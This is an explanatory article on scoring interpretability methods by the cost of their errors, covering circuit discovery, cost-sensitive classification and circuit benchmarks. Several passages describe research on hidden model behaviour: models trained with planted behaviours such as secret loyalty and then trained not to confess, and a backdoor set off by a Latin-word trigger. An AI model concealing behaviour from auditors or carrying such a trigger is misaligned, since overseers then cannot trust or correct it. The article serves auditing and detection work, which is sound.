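# Weighting interpretability errors by their consequences

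## What counts as an error in interpretability, and what counts as its consequence?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that looks for the parts of a neural network that produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program controlled by a great many numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its job. The designers choose the training process but not what the network learns from it, so nobody can tell from the design how the finished model reaches an answer. Much of the interest in this research comes from concerns about safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that deceptive reasoning may leave traces in a model's internal activity even when the model's answers show no sign of it.

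Interpretability methods make mistakes, both overlooking things that are in the model and reporting things that aren't. Researchers usually score a method by counting how many of the known parts or hidden behaviours it finds. This treats every omission alike, but for someone searching a model for danger, overlooking one mechanism that leaks passwords could matter more than overlooking fifty that place commas. Before researchers can weight errors by their consequences, they have to decide what counts as an error and what counts as a consequence, because neither word has a single meaning in this field.

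### Components, circuits and ablation

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of artificial neurons, which transforms the information at each position. The components of a model are its heads, neurons and blocks, and the connections between them, which researchers call edges. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

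Almost any reader would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They then worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to make later heads attend less to the repeated name. The later heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence as the prediction. The full account includes several supporting groups, for a total of 26 heads.

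Those heads and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of components and edges proposed to explain one behaviour. A circuit is a hypothesis about the mechanism, which is the set of parts that actually produces the behaviour, so the two can differ.

Researchers test the hypothesis by ablation, which means replacing a component's signal with something uninformative and watching what changes. The crudest replacement is zero. This gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the signal's usual level. They instead used the signal's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. Another option is the component's value on a different input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, bases its tests on this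 kind of replacement because the component then takes only values that really occur in the model. A circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the full model when everything outside it is ablated.

Ablation changes the model being studied, and this weakness affects everything that relies on the method. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally don't copy it began to do so. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe a more general form of the problem. Ablating the surroundings of a circuit alters the conditions in which it runs, so a circuit may score well because it works under the altered conditions. In 13% to 24% of the pairs of candidate circuits they compared, depending on the discovery method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

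### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a real mechanism or behaviour that a method fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is one that the method reports but that does not exist. Recall is the share of real items that the method finds, with each counted once, so a method that finds eight of ten has a recall of 80% however many false alarms it raises. Recall is usually paired with precision, the share of reported items that are real, because a method can reach perfect recall by reporting every part of the model.

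Both numbers need an answer key, and nobody has one for an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues could compute this kind of score only for a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. Even after a careful human analysis, people can disagree about what belongs in the key. Suppose a method omits the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. Those heads do not move the name on ordinary sentences, so a description of how the model normally works can leave them out. But an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about them, because they will restore it.

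The key also depends on what kind of thing the method looks for. The examples so far have been components, but many methods look for features, which are concepts as the model represents them internally. A feature may correspond to a pattern of activity across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. For instance, researchers found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. When they amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

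A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to break a model's activity down into many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. To test whether such tools find the right patterns, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and most of them rare. All four designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost entirely the most frequent ones. The 71% score made the three weaker designs look fairly good because common, strong features dominate it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the misses, since the same three designs also failed when every feature was equally common. Still, the score should give little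 comfort to an auditor worried about a rare feature.

A method may also have to find a whole behaviour, such as a habit of flattering the user, without necessarily locating any part of the model that causes it. Researchers can test this in an auditing game, where they deliberately train a behaviour into a model, so that they know the correct answer, and ask auditors who do not know this planted behaviour to search for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained an open model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained it not to confess when asked. Their 14 behaviours range from flattery and self-promotion, which turn up in many responses, to secret loyalty to a country, which may surface only when the conversation touches on a relevant subject.

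The scoring rule in that test defines an error. An automated investigator ends its search with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. A search therefore counts as a miss only if all ten guesses are wrong, and nine false alarms carry no penalty if the tenth guess is right. The rule gives flattery and secret loyalty the same weight as planted behaviours.

An investigation can succeed at one level and fail at another. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. The trigger was a particular sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German. They ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the triggered switch, and again by how much each contributed to ordinary use of the language.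 Depending on the model and the language, roughly three to six heads ranked in the top ten on both lists. An investigator could do fine on component recall by finding one of these shared heads, and correctly label it as a head that sets the output language, without suspecting that a trigger exists.

### What an error can cost

The narrowest meaning of "consequence" is a change in the model's output. Pick a score M for the behaviour, such as the margin by which the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The effect of a component S on one input x is the difference that ablating S makes to the score, and Barez and colleagues define the average effect over the inputs that make up the behaviour:

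average effect of S = average over x of [ M(full model on x) − M(model with S ablated on x) ]

A weight set in this way is an effect weight. Anyone with access to the model can measure it without having to judge what is dangerous. But the weight depends on which inputs someone chooses, and a component that never acts on those inputs gets a weight of zero. Effects can also cancel in the average if a component raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on others.

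Outside the laboratory, "consequence" more often means harm, such as money lost, a patient wrongly treated or a weapon built. A severity weight is set by how much harm a behaviour would do if it went unnoticed. Ablation can't measure this, because the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. The weight also mixes how probable a harm is with how severe it is. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes the two and defines risk as their combination. A behaviour that does slight damage every day and one that does terrible damage once a decade might get similar weights, so whoever sets the weights has to say how they combined probability and severity.

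*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI advice on medical consultations, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. It measures weighted recall, which is the weight of the items found divided by the weight of all the real items. Here the items are the appropriate actions in a case, and those found are the ones the AI system covered, so omitting one severe item lowers recall as much as omitting 24 mild ones. The benchmark depends on experts having written down in advance what a good answer contains, and most auditors of language models can't expect to have such a list.

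The consequences of an error also depend on what somebody decides after reading the result. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the thousand features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer, when the deception runs through features whose descriptions look innocent. They give a similar warning about reporting "we found no deception circuit" when the analysis covered 30% of the model's computations. In both cases, the harm comes from a reader becoming less careful. On this view, a miss does no harm if the team would have withheld the model anyway, or if another safeguard catches the behaviour later. A severity weight is based on the assumption that the behaviour goes unnoticed, so it is cautious, and probably too high where there are several layers of safeguards.

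### When the two weights disagree

Effect weights and severity weights measure different things, so they can disagree. For example, one component might place commas and shift the output score by 0.2 on every input, while another reveals a stored password, shifting the score by 10 on one input in 10,000 and doing nothing on the rest. Their average effects are 0.2 and 0.001, so the comma component gets 200 times the effect weight. But a model that answers a million questions a day, with inputs in the same proportions, would reveal the password about a hundred times daily.

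The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real models. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that attention heads left out of the Mary-and-John circuit barely affect the model's correct answers but account for most of its rare mistakes. Their result is evidence that a small average effect can conceal a rare behaviour, but a wrong name is harmless, so it doesn't indicate how often such behaviours are dangerous. A rare behaviour can also depend on components with large average effects. The Latin trigger for German that Lasnier and colleagues traced works partly through heads that the model also uses for ordinary German. When they ablated these shared heads, the model became worse at predicting German text even without the trigger. Weighting by effect would lead an investigator to those heads because they matter for ordinary German, whether or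 not they are involved in the trigger. For French, the same ablation made no significant difference in the two larger models.

A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. A model contains ten mechanisms. Missing any one of the first nine in an audit causes 1 unit of harm, and missing the tenth causes 100, for a total of 109. Method A finds the first nine. Method B finds the tenth and four of the others. The last column also assumes that the tenth mechanism rarely acts, so its average effect is one hundredth of each other mechanism's.

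| Method | Mechanisms found | Recall | Recall weighted by severity | Recall weighted by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine cheap | 90% | 9/109, about 8% | 9/9.01, about 99.9% |
| B | one costly, four cheap | 50% | 104/109, about 95% | 4.01/9.01, about 45% |

Method A is well ahead on the unweighted count. Weighting by effect widens its lead, but weighting by severity puts the other method ahead. A reader told only that a method had "high weighted recall" could not tell which of the two it was.

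The exact figure of 100 matters less than it seems to. If the dangerous mechanism has severity c and each of the others has severity 1, severity-weighted recall is 9/(9 + c) for A and (4 + c)/(9 + c) for B, so B scores higher whenever c is greater than 5. An auditor can therefore prefer B without knowing whether the dangerous mechanism is 50 or 500 times as bad as the others, as long as it is more than five times as bad. The example is also easy because the auditor already has the full list of ten mechanisms and their severities, and neither method has raised a false alarm. Even so, the auditor has to decide which score to use, because unweighted recall favors A and severity-weighted recall favors B.

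## How do you score a classifier whose mistakes cost different amounts?

The choice between those scores is an old one in machine learning. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. Banks and hospitals have long used classifiers for which some mistakes are much more harmful than others. An auditor deciding whether a mechanism is dangerous is also sorting items into classes, so much of the same theory applies.

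### The rule of least expected cost

The standard account comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It starts from a cost matrix, a table with a row for each possible decision and a column for each possible truth. For an auditor who can either flag a mechanism or pass it, the matrix looks like this:

| | Actually harmless | Actually dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | c00 | c01 (miss) |
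| Flag | c10 (false alarm) | c11 |

Suppose the mechanism is dangerous with probability p. Flagging it then costs (1 − p) × c10 + p × c11 on average, and passing it costs (1 − p) × c00 + p × c01. The auditor should take whichever is cheaper. The two are equal at the threshold

p* = (c10 − c00) / (c10 − c00 + c01 − c11)

and above it flagging is cheaper. If correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A mechanism with a 2% chance of being dangerous costs 0.98 on average to flag and 1.98 to pass, so the auditor should flag it even though it is harmless 49 times out of 50. A classifier built to make as few mistakes as possible would use a threshold of 50% and pass it.

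The rule needs a probability, which many interpretability methods don't produce. An average effect of 0.2 on the output doesn't mean that a component has a 20% chance of being dangerous. When probabilities are available, Elkan recommends training the classifier as usual and only then using the costs to set the threshold. He argued that the common alternative, duplicating or discarding training examples to give the costly class enough influence, made little difference to the standard methods he examined.

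His advice to move the threshold gives the best decisions at every cost ratio only if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) showed in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*. They tried to separate two overlapping clouds of points with a straight line and found that the best line turned as the cost ratio changed, until the lines for the two extremes were at right angles. A new threshold only slides a fixed line sideways, so it could not match this. In such cases, they prefer to weight the training examples by cost. They also point out that only the product of frequency and cost matters, so if dangerous items become ten times rarer relative to harmless ones and a miss becomes ten times costlier, the best classifier stays the same.

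### Measuring every cost from the same baseline

Elkan sets two conditions for a sensible cost matrix. Flagging a harmless item must cost more than passing it (c10 > c00), and passing a dangerous item must cost more than flagging it (c01 > c11). If only the first condition fails, flagging everything minimizes cost, and if only the second fails, passing everything does, so neither case needs a classifier.

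Multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number changes no decision, because it only changes the unit. Adding the same amount to every entry changes no decision either, because it only moves the baseline. Costs of 10 and 990 lead to the same 1% threshold as costs of 1 and 99, so an auditor setting severity weights needs only the ratio of the two costs.

All the entries in a cost matrix must be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a matrix that set the cost of lending to a defaulter at 5, the cost of rejecting a good customer at 1, and the cost of either correct decision at 0. The 5 is what the bank loses when a borrower defaults, and the 1 is the profit it misses when it turns away someone who would have repaid. But after a rejection the bank has the same amount of money whatever the applicant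 would have done, so Elkan argued that the two entries for rejection, here 1 and 0, must be equal.

He checked this with two imaginary groups of four customers. The first group has one customer for each cell of the matrix, so the bank loses 5 on the defaulter and earns 1 on the good borrower, for a net loss of 4. The second group consists of four good borrowers, who earn the bank 4. The bank is therefore 8 better off with the second group, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. Measuring every cost from the bank's position before the decision corrects this. Both rejections then cost 0, a default costs 5 and a repaid loan costs −1, so the totals are 4 and −4.

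The mistake in the German matrix happens not to change any loan decision. With either version, the bank should reject an applicant whose chance of defaulting is above one in six. But the mistake makes the total cost wrong, which matters here because a score is a total. A safety audit could easily repeat the error. Withholding a model loses the same revenue whether or not the danger is real, so a scorer who counts that loss for false alarms but not for correct ones is using two baselines.

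### When each item has its own cost

The matrices so far penalize every miss equally, but overlooking a stolen card payment of €5,000 costs far more than overlooking one of €10. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2015) gives each transaction its own matrix. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and every alert costs a fixed investigation fee, whether or not it uncovers a fraud. Elkan's formula then reduces to the fee divided by the amount. With a fee of €5 (an invented figure), the bank should investigate the €10 payment only if fraud is at least 50% likely, but the €5,000 payment if it is at least 0.1% likely. If a payment is smaller than the fee, the threshold is above 100%, so an investigation is never worthwhile. Such a payment violates Elkan's second condition, because catching the fraud costs more than missing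 it.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues applied this to 236,735 transactions from a European card processor, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. They scored each method by its savings, the proportion it cuts from the total cost of flagging every transaction or flagging none, whichever is cheaper. A method that catches hundreds of tiny frauds but misses the large ones can have respectable recall and negative savings. On these data, choosing the cheaper decision for each transaction raised the savings of all three standard classifiers they tried.

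Severity weights for mechanisms are costs of this sort, with a separate figure for each mechanism. But the bank has a large advantage because it knows the amount of every payment, while someone has to estimate how severe each mechanism is.

### When nobody knows the costs

Often the most that anyone can say is that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, showed how much a comparison can still establish. They combine the costs and the frequency of each class into one number between 0 and 1, here called w:

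w = (share dangerous × cost of a miss) / (share dangerous × cost of a miss + share harmless × cost of a false alarm)

The expected cost of a classifier, as a fraction of the worst possible cost, is then

cost = miss rate × w + false-alarm rate × (1 − w)

where the miss rate is the share of dangerous items that the classifier passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Plotted against w, each classifier is a straight line. If one line is lower everywhere, that classifier is better and nobody needs to know the costs. If the lines cross, the user has to know only which side of the crossing applies. On a dataset of Japanese credit applications, Drummond and Holte compared a full decision tree with a much simpler classifier that uses a single rule. The lines crossed at 0.445, with the tree cheaper below that value and the single rule cheaper above it. The earlier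 comparison of methods A and B, in which B won whenever the dangerous mechanism was more than five times as bad as the others, works in the same way.

The plot also shows when a classifier is worse than no classifier at all. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced another researcher's experiment on sonar data, which had tested cost ratios up to 10 to 1. They found that, at ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, putting every item in the same class would have had a lower cost than using one group of classifiers, which were trained on duplicated examples. An auditor who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should check for this, because flagging everything may be hard to beat.

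Many researchers avoid the question by reporting the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Most classifiers give each item a score and let the user choose the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC looks neutral because researchers can compute it without specifying how bad each kind of mistake is.

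Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that the AUC still depends on assumptions about costs. If the user picks the best threshold for each cost ratio, the AUC is equivalent to an average loss over many cost ratios, and the weights in that average depend on the scores of the classifier being tested. Comparing two classifiers by AUC can therefore mean treating a miss as, say, twice as bad as a false alarm for one classifier and five times as bad for the other. Hand likens this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

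Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. The original default distribution peaks at equal costs and falls towards the extremes. It would suit a safety audit badly because it gives only about 0.03% of its weight to cases in which a miss is more than 99 times as costly as a false alarm. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) reconsiders the choice of default. Hand recommends that researchers who know something about the costs use their own distribution and also report the result from the default.

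Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended the AUC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, a direct reply to Hand, and gave a broader account in *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018). They argue that a classifier's score has no cost until somebody decides how to set the threshold. They assumed that every split of the total cost between a miss and a false alarm is equally likely, then calculated the expected loss for different ways of setting the threshold, which produced several familiar metrics. A fixed threshold gives the error rate. A random one gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the truth. Elkan's threshold gives the Brier score, the average of the squared gap. The AUC corresponds to a user who ignores the probabilities and flags a share of the items equal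 to the miss's share of the total cost. If a miss costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, this user flags 99% of the items.

They illustrated this with two models tested on the same data. Lower losses are better.

| How the user sets the threshold | Matching metric | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At Elkan's threshold | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
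| By the share of items to flag | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A puts the items in a better order, but its scores are poor probabilities. It does worse under the first two rules and better under the third, where only the order matters. So Hand and his critics can both be right. He assumed that users choose the best threshold for each cost ratio, while his critics considered users who choose thresholds in other ways.

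Both sides of this dispute accept a point that is useful for interpretability, which is that a score without explicit weights still has implicit ones. Plain recall gives every miss a weight of 1, however dangerous the mechanism, and every false alarm a weight of 0. The AuditBench rule allows nine wrong guesses without penalty. The objection that severity weights are arbitrary has some merit, but equal weights are also a choice, and Hand complains that people usually make it for convenience.

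### Two recent tests

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, September 2026) provides a fairly clean test of what severity weights do. A simulated robot made 2,000 crossings of an arena with eight obstacles, and classifiers predicted from its recent sensor readings whether something would go wrong in the next five seconds or so. The study assigned a severity of 1 to straying from the path, 5 to coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 to a collision. In the weighted version, more severe failures counted for more during training.

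Ferzana reports three scores designed for unequal costs. High-severity recall is recall computed only on failures that cost 5 or more. The cost detection rate is weighted recall, with each failure weighted by its cost. Cost-weighted F1 adapts F1, the usual way to combine precision and recall in one number. It gives each failure a weight of 1 plus its cost, whether the classifier finds or misses it, and each false alarm a weight of 1.

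These results are for logistic regression, the simplest classifier in the study. "Adaptive" weights also increase when the robot is moving fast, close to an obstacle or getting unreliable readings.

| Training | High-severity recall | Cost detection rate | Cost-weighted F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted by severity | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.143 |
| Fixed severity weights | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.935 | 0.333 |
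| Adaptive weights | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.499 |

Fixed weights reduced the cost of missed failures from 1,940 to 313, and adaptive weights reduced it to 82. But the false-alarm rate more than tripled over the same changes, and any classifier can find more failures by raising more alarms. When Ferzana set the thresholds so that both weighted versions had a false-alarm rate of about 0.333, high-severity recall was 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed ones, so nearly all the adaptive version's advantage had come from raising more alarms. There is no matched comparison between fixed weights and no weights. However, fixed weights lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.943 to 0.934, so they didn't make the classifier better at telling failures in general from normal driving.

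Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false alarm, which neither high-severity recall nor the cost detection rate includes. The evaluation kept every failure but only about one in nine of the normal moments. A rough calculation from Ferzana's figures, scaled up to include all the normal moments, suggests that fixed weights would avoid roughly 8,100 units of missed cost and add about 51,000 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about a sixth as much as a path deviation.

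The choice of classifier mattered more than the weights. XGBoost, a stronger method that combines many decision trees, had a missed-failure cost of only 24 without severity weights, compared with 313 for the weighted logistic regression. The robot never collided with anything in the main simulation, so "high severity" there meant near-misses. Ferzana ran another 600 episodes with a clumsier robot, and 108 of them ended in a collision. Fixed weights raised recall on collisions from 0.850 to 0.966, with a false-alarm rate of 0.413. Adaptive weights raised recall to 0.984, but the classifier then flagged 80% of normal moments.

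Another approach, which doesn't require assigning a cost to a miss, is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and compare recall at that level. Drummond and Holte describe two versions of it. The Neyman-Pearson criterion, from statistics, fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and picks the classifier with the best recall below it. The other version fixes the number of cases that the staff can examine, which may better fit an audit team that has two weeks.

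*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of this level can matter. The researchers tested language models on detecting unsafe text and on detecting answers that a source document didn't support. Each model gave its verdict either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning generally improved accuracy. But when the researchers tightened the threshold until a classifier wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless items, a model fine-tuned for safety detection found 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At its default threshold, the reasoning version found 76.9% but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless texts.

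The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the models reasoned, they became more certain of their verdicts, including the wrong ones. In one example, a model's estimate that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A strict threshold can't remove false alarms like that without also removing many correct detections. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the strengths of each, at least in the tests on unsupported answers. Reasoning did help on one set of questions about COVID-19, where it raised recall at the 1% level from 26.6% to 70.6%. The tests used open models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may differ in current systems. Choosing an auditing tool by its average accuracy is still risky, because the tool that was better on average was often worse at the setting where a company would use it.

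A 1% limit on the false-alarm rate may also be less strict than it sounds. If one text in 1,000 is unsafe, a detector at that limit with 40% recall raises about 25 false alarms for each unsafe text it finds.

### Where mechanisms don't fit the theory

Drummond and Holte state that their method treats the total cost as the sum of the costs of the individual mistakes. This is nearly true for card payments, but mechanisms can depend on one another. Suppose that either of two mechanisms can produce the same dangerous behaviour, which has a severity of 100. If finding one of them is enough to stop the model's release, missing only one has no cost, and missing both has a cost of 100. If engineers instead want to remove the behaviour, missing either one leaves it in place, so the cost is the full 100. Giving each mechanism a weight of 50 is wrong in both cases. The backup heads in the Mary-and-John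 circuit, which take over when others are ablated, are a harmless example of this kind of dependence.

The theory also starts from a complete list of possible errors. The bank knows that every payment is either fraudulent or legitimate, and it usually learns which. But an auditor can assign a severity only to mechanisms that somebody has thought of. A mechanism that nobody has listed adds nothing to the denominator of weighted recall, so an audit can miss it and still score 100%.

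## Do circuit benchmarks count components or measure their effects?

Researchers who automate the search for circuits also lack lists of the correct components. At first they relied on earlier human analyses and counted how much of a published circuit a program could find. Since 2024 they have mostly measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, and they count components mainly in small models whose circuits they built themselves.

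### Counting edges against a reference circuit

The slowest part of analysing a circuit by hand is testing its connections, or edges, one at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies inputs that bring out the behaviour and matching corrupted inputs that don't. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards, replacing the signal on each edge with the signal from the corrupted input. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the reduced model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

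One test of ACDC was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

To compare ACDC with other methods, Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as classification. Every edge in the published circuit is a positive, every other edge is a negative, and the score is the area under the ROC curve. Each edge counts once regardless of the size of its effect, even though ACDC uses effect sizes to decide which edges to keep. The score also penalizes false alarms only lightly, because a 1% false-alarm rate in GPT-2 small means more than 300 wrong edges, several times as many as ACDC kept for Greater-Than.

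ACDC had the largest area under the curve on three of the five circuits, but its results depended heavily on the choice of replacement signal. On two tiny models with known algorithms, it did poorly when the replacement signals came from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when they were zeros.

A published circuit can also be a poor standard for scoring other circuits. In the Docstring task, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit for this task gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of new prompts. Circuits from three of the four automatic methods they tested did slightly better on average. Scoring those circuits by their match to the published one would penalize the methods for each edge that differed.

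The alternative is to build a model whose circuit is known. Tracr can compile a short program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of an ordinary model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 models that look more natural to carry out known algorithms. They first assigned each step of an algorithm to particular components of the new model. During training, they copied a component's signal from a run on one input into a run on another, made the corresponding swap in the original algorithm, and adjusted the model until the two outputs matched. They also swapped signals in components outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output. Without this second kind of swap, unassigned components carried out part of the algorithm. The 16 main models passed both checks on every validation input.

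With these answer keys, Gupta and colleagues could separate methods that had nearly tied when scored against circuits identified by people. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). But the models are very small, and each performs only one task. Their answer keys are valid only for that task's inputs, because the training doesn't stop unassigned components from acting on other inputs.

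Even for a known circuit, the number of edges depends on the rule for listing them. InterpBench specifies components, which Geng and colleagues had to convert into edges. For one model, the listed graph gave 30 edges, but running only those edges lost signals that the components sent elsewhere. Keeping every outgoing connection from those components gave 587 edges. A method that found only the 30 listed edges would have 100% recall on the first list and about 5% on the second.

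### A high count and a useless circuit

ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching is a faster approximation, and it did very well when judged by counting components, because its circuits shared most of their components with the published ones. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested whether those circuits worked. For the Mary-and-John task, the method's smallest circuit containing at least 90% of the published circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

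Faithfulness in this sense is a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

where m is the score for the behaviour, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, N is the full network, and "empty" is the network with everything ablated. On the Mary-and-John sentences, the margin by which GPT-2 small prefers the right name averages 3.80 in the full model and 0.03 when every signal comes from the corrupted input. A circuit with a margin of 1.9 therefore has a faithfulness of about 50%. The circuit with 0% preferred the right name no more than a fully ablated model did, although it contained nine tenths of the components that people had identified.

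This is partly because the test counted components, and a circuit can contain the right attention heads but lack the connections between them. The published circuit also leaves out the blocks of neurons, so counting matches with it can't show whether a method found the blocks that matter.

A subject-verb agreement task shows how much one connection, or edge, can matter. GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". Hanna and colleagues found that edge attribution patching gave completely unfaithful circuits until they allowed it 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the edge from the input to the first block of neurons, which the other methods all ranked highly. At about 250 edges, its circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact testing than an improved version's circuit did, but it was much less faithful. Missing that one edge would lower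 recall by 0.4 percentage points in a reference circuit of 250 edges.

When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, the share of components that two circuits had in common correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86). Much of that correlation came from the easy cases, where the circuits were almost the same or had little in common. Between those extremes, overlap predicted little. For example, the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had 58% of their combined components in common. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task, a difference that symmetrical measures of overlap miss because they give both directions the same value.

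Hanna and colleagues suggested an intermediate measure that compares circuits edge by edge but weights each edge by its importance. Researchers would have to publish an importance score for every edge in their circuits, but many publish only a list of the edges.

### How attribution patching estimates an effect

Measuring an edge's effect exactly requires replacing its signal and rerunning the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so this takes 32,491 runs for each input. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects from gradients, the rates at which the model's score changes when each signal changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes all the gradients.

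The method first runs the model on the corrupted input and records the output of every component. It then does the same for the clean input and makes a backward pass to get the gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · g

where z is the output of u on the clean input, z′ is its output on the corrupted one, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. The loss is the behaviour score with its sign reversed, so a positive estimate means that the replacement would harm the behaviour. The method assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from z to z′.

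That assumption can fail badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edge carries a signal of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. As the signal rises from 0 to 0.5, the model's margin for the right name climbs steadily from 0 to 10, and then it stays at 10. Replacing the clean signal with the corrupted one would lower the margin by 10 points. But the curve is flat at the clean value of 1, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

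Hanna and colleagues corrected this with integrated gradients, an existing technique for attributing a model's output to parts of its input. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and uses the average in place of g:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

In the invented example, assume that blending the inputs blends the signal in the same proportions. With five steps, the signal is then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 20 at the first two points and zero at the other three, so the average slope is 8. This gives an estimated loss of 8 points, which is much closer to the true loss of 10. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps, after finding that three were enough on the tasks they checked.

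EAP-IG matched or exceeded the faithfulness of the older method on most of the six tasks. It wasn't consistently more accurate about the size of each effect, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact testing. Its advantage was among the 50 or so most important edges. A measure that gave equal weight to every position in the ranking would have favoured the older method, even though that method was worse at finding faithful circuits.

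### The two scores in MIB

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses this definition of faithfulness but does not settle on one circuit size. A method submits circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. It then computes two areas:

CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

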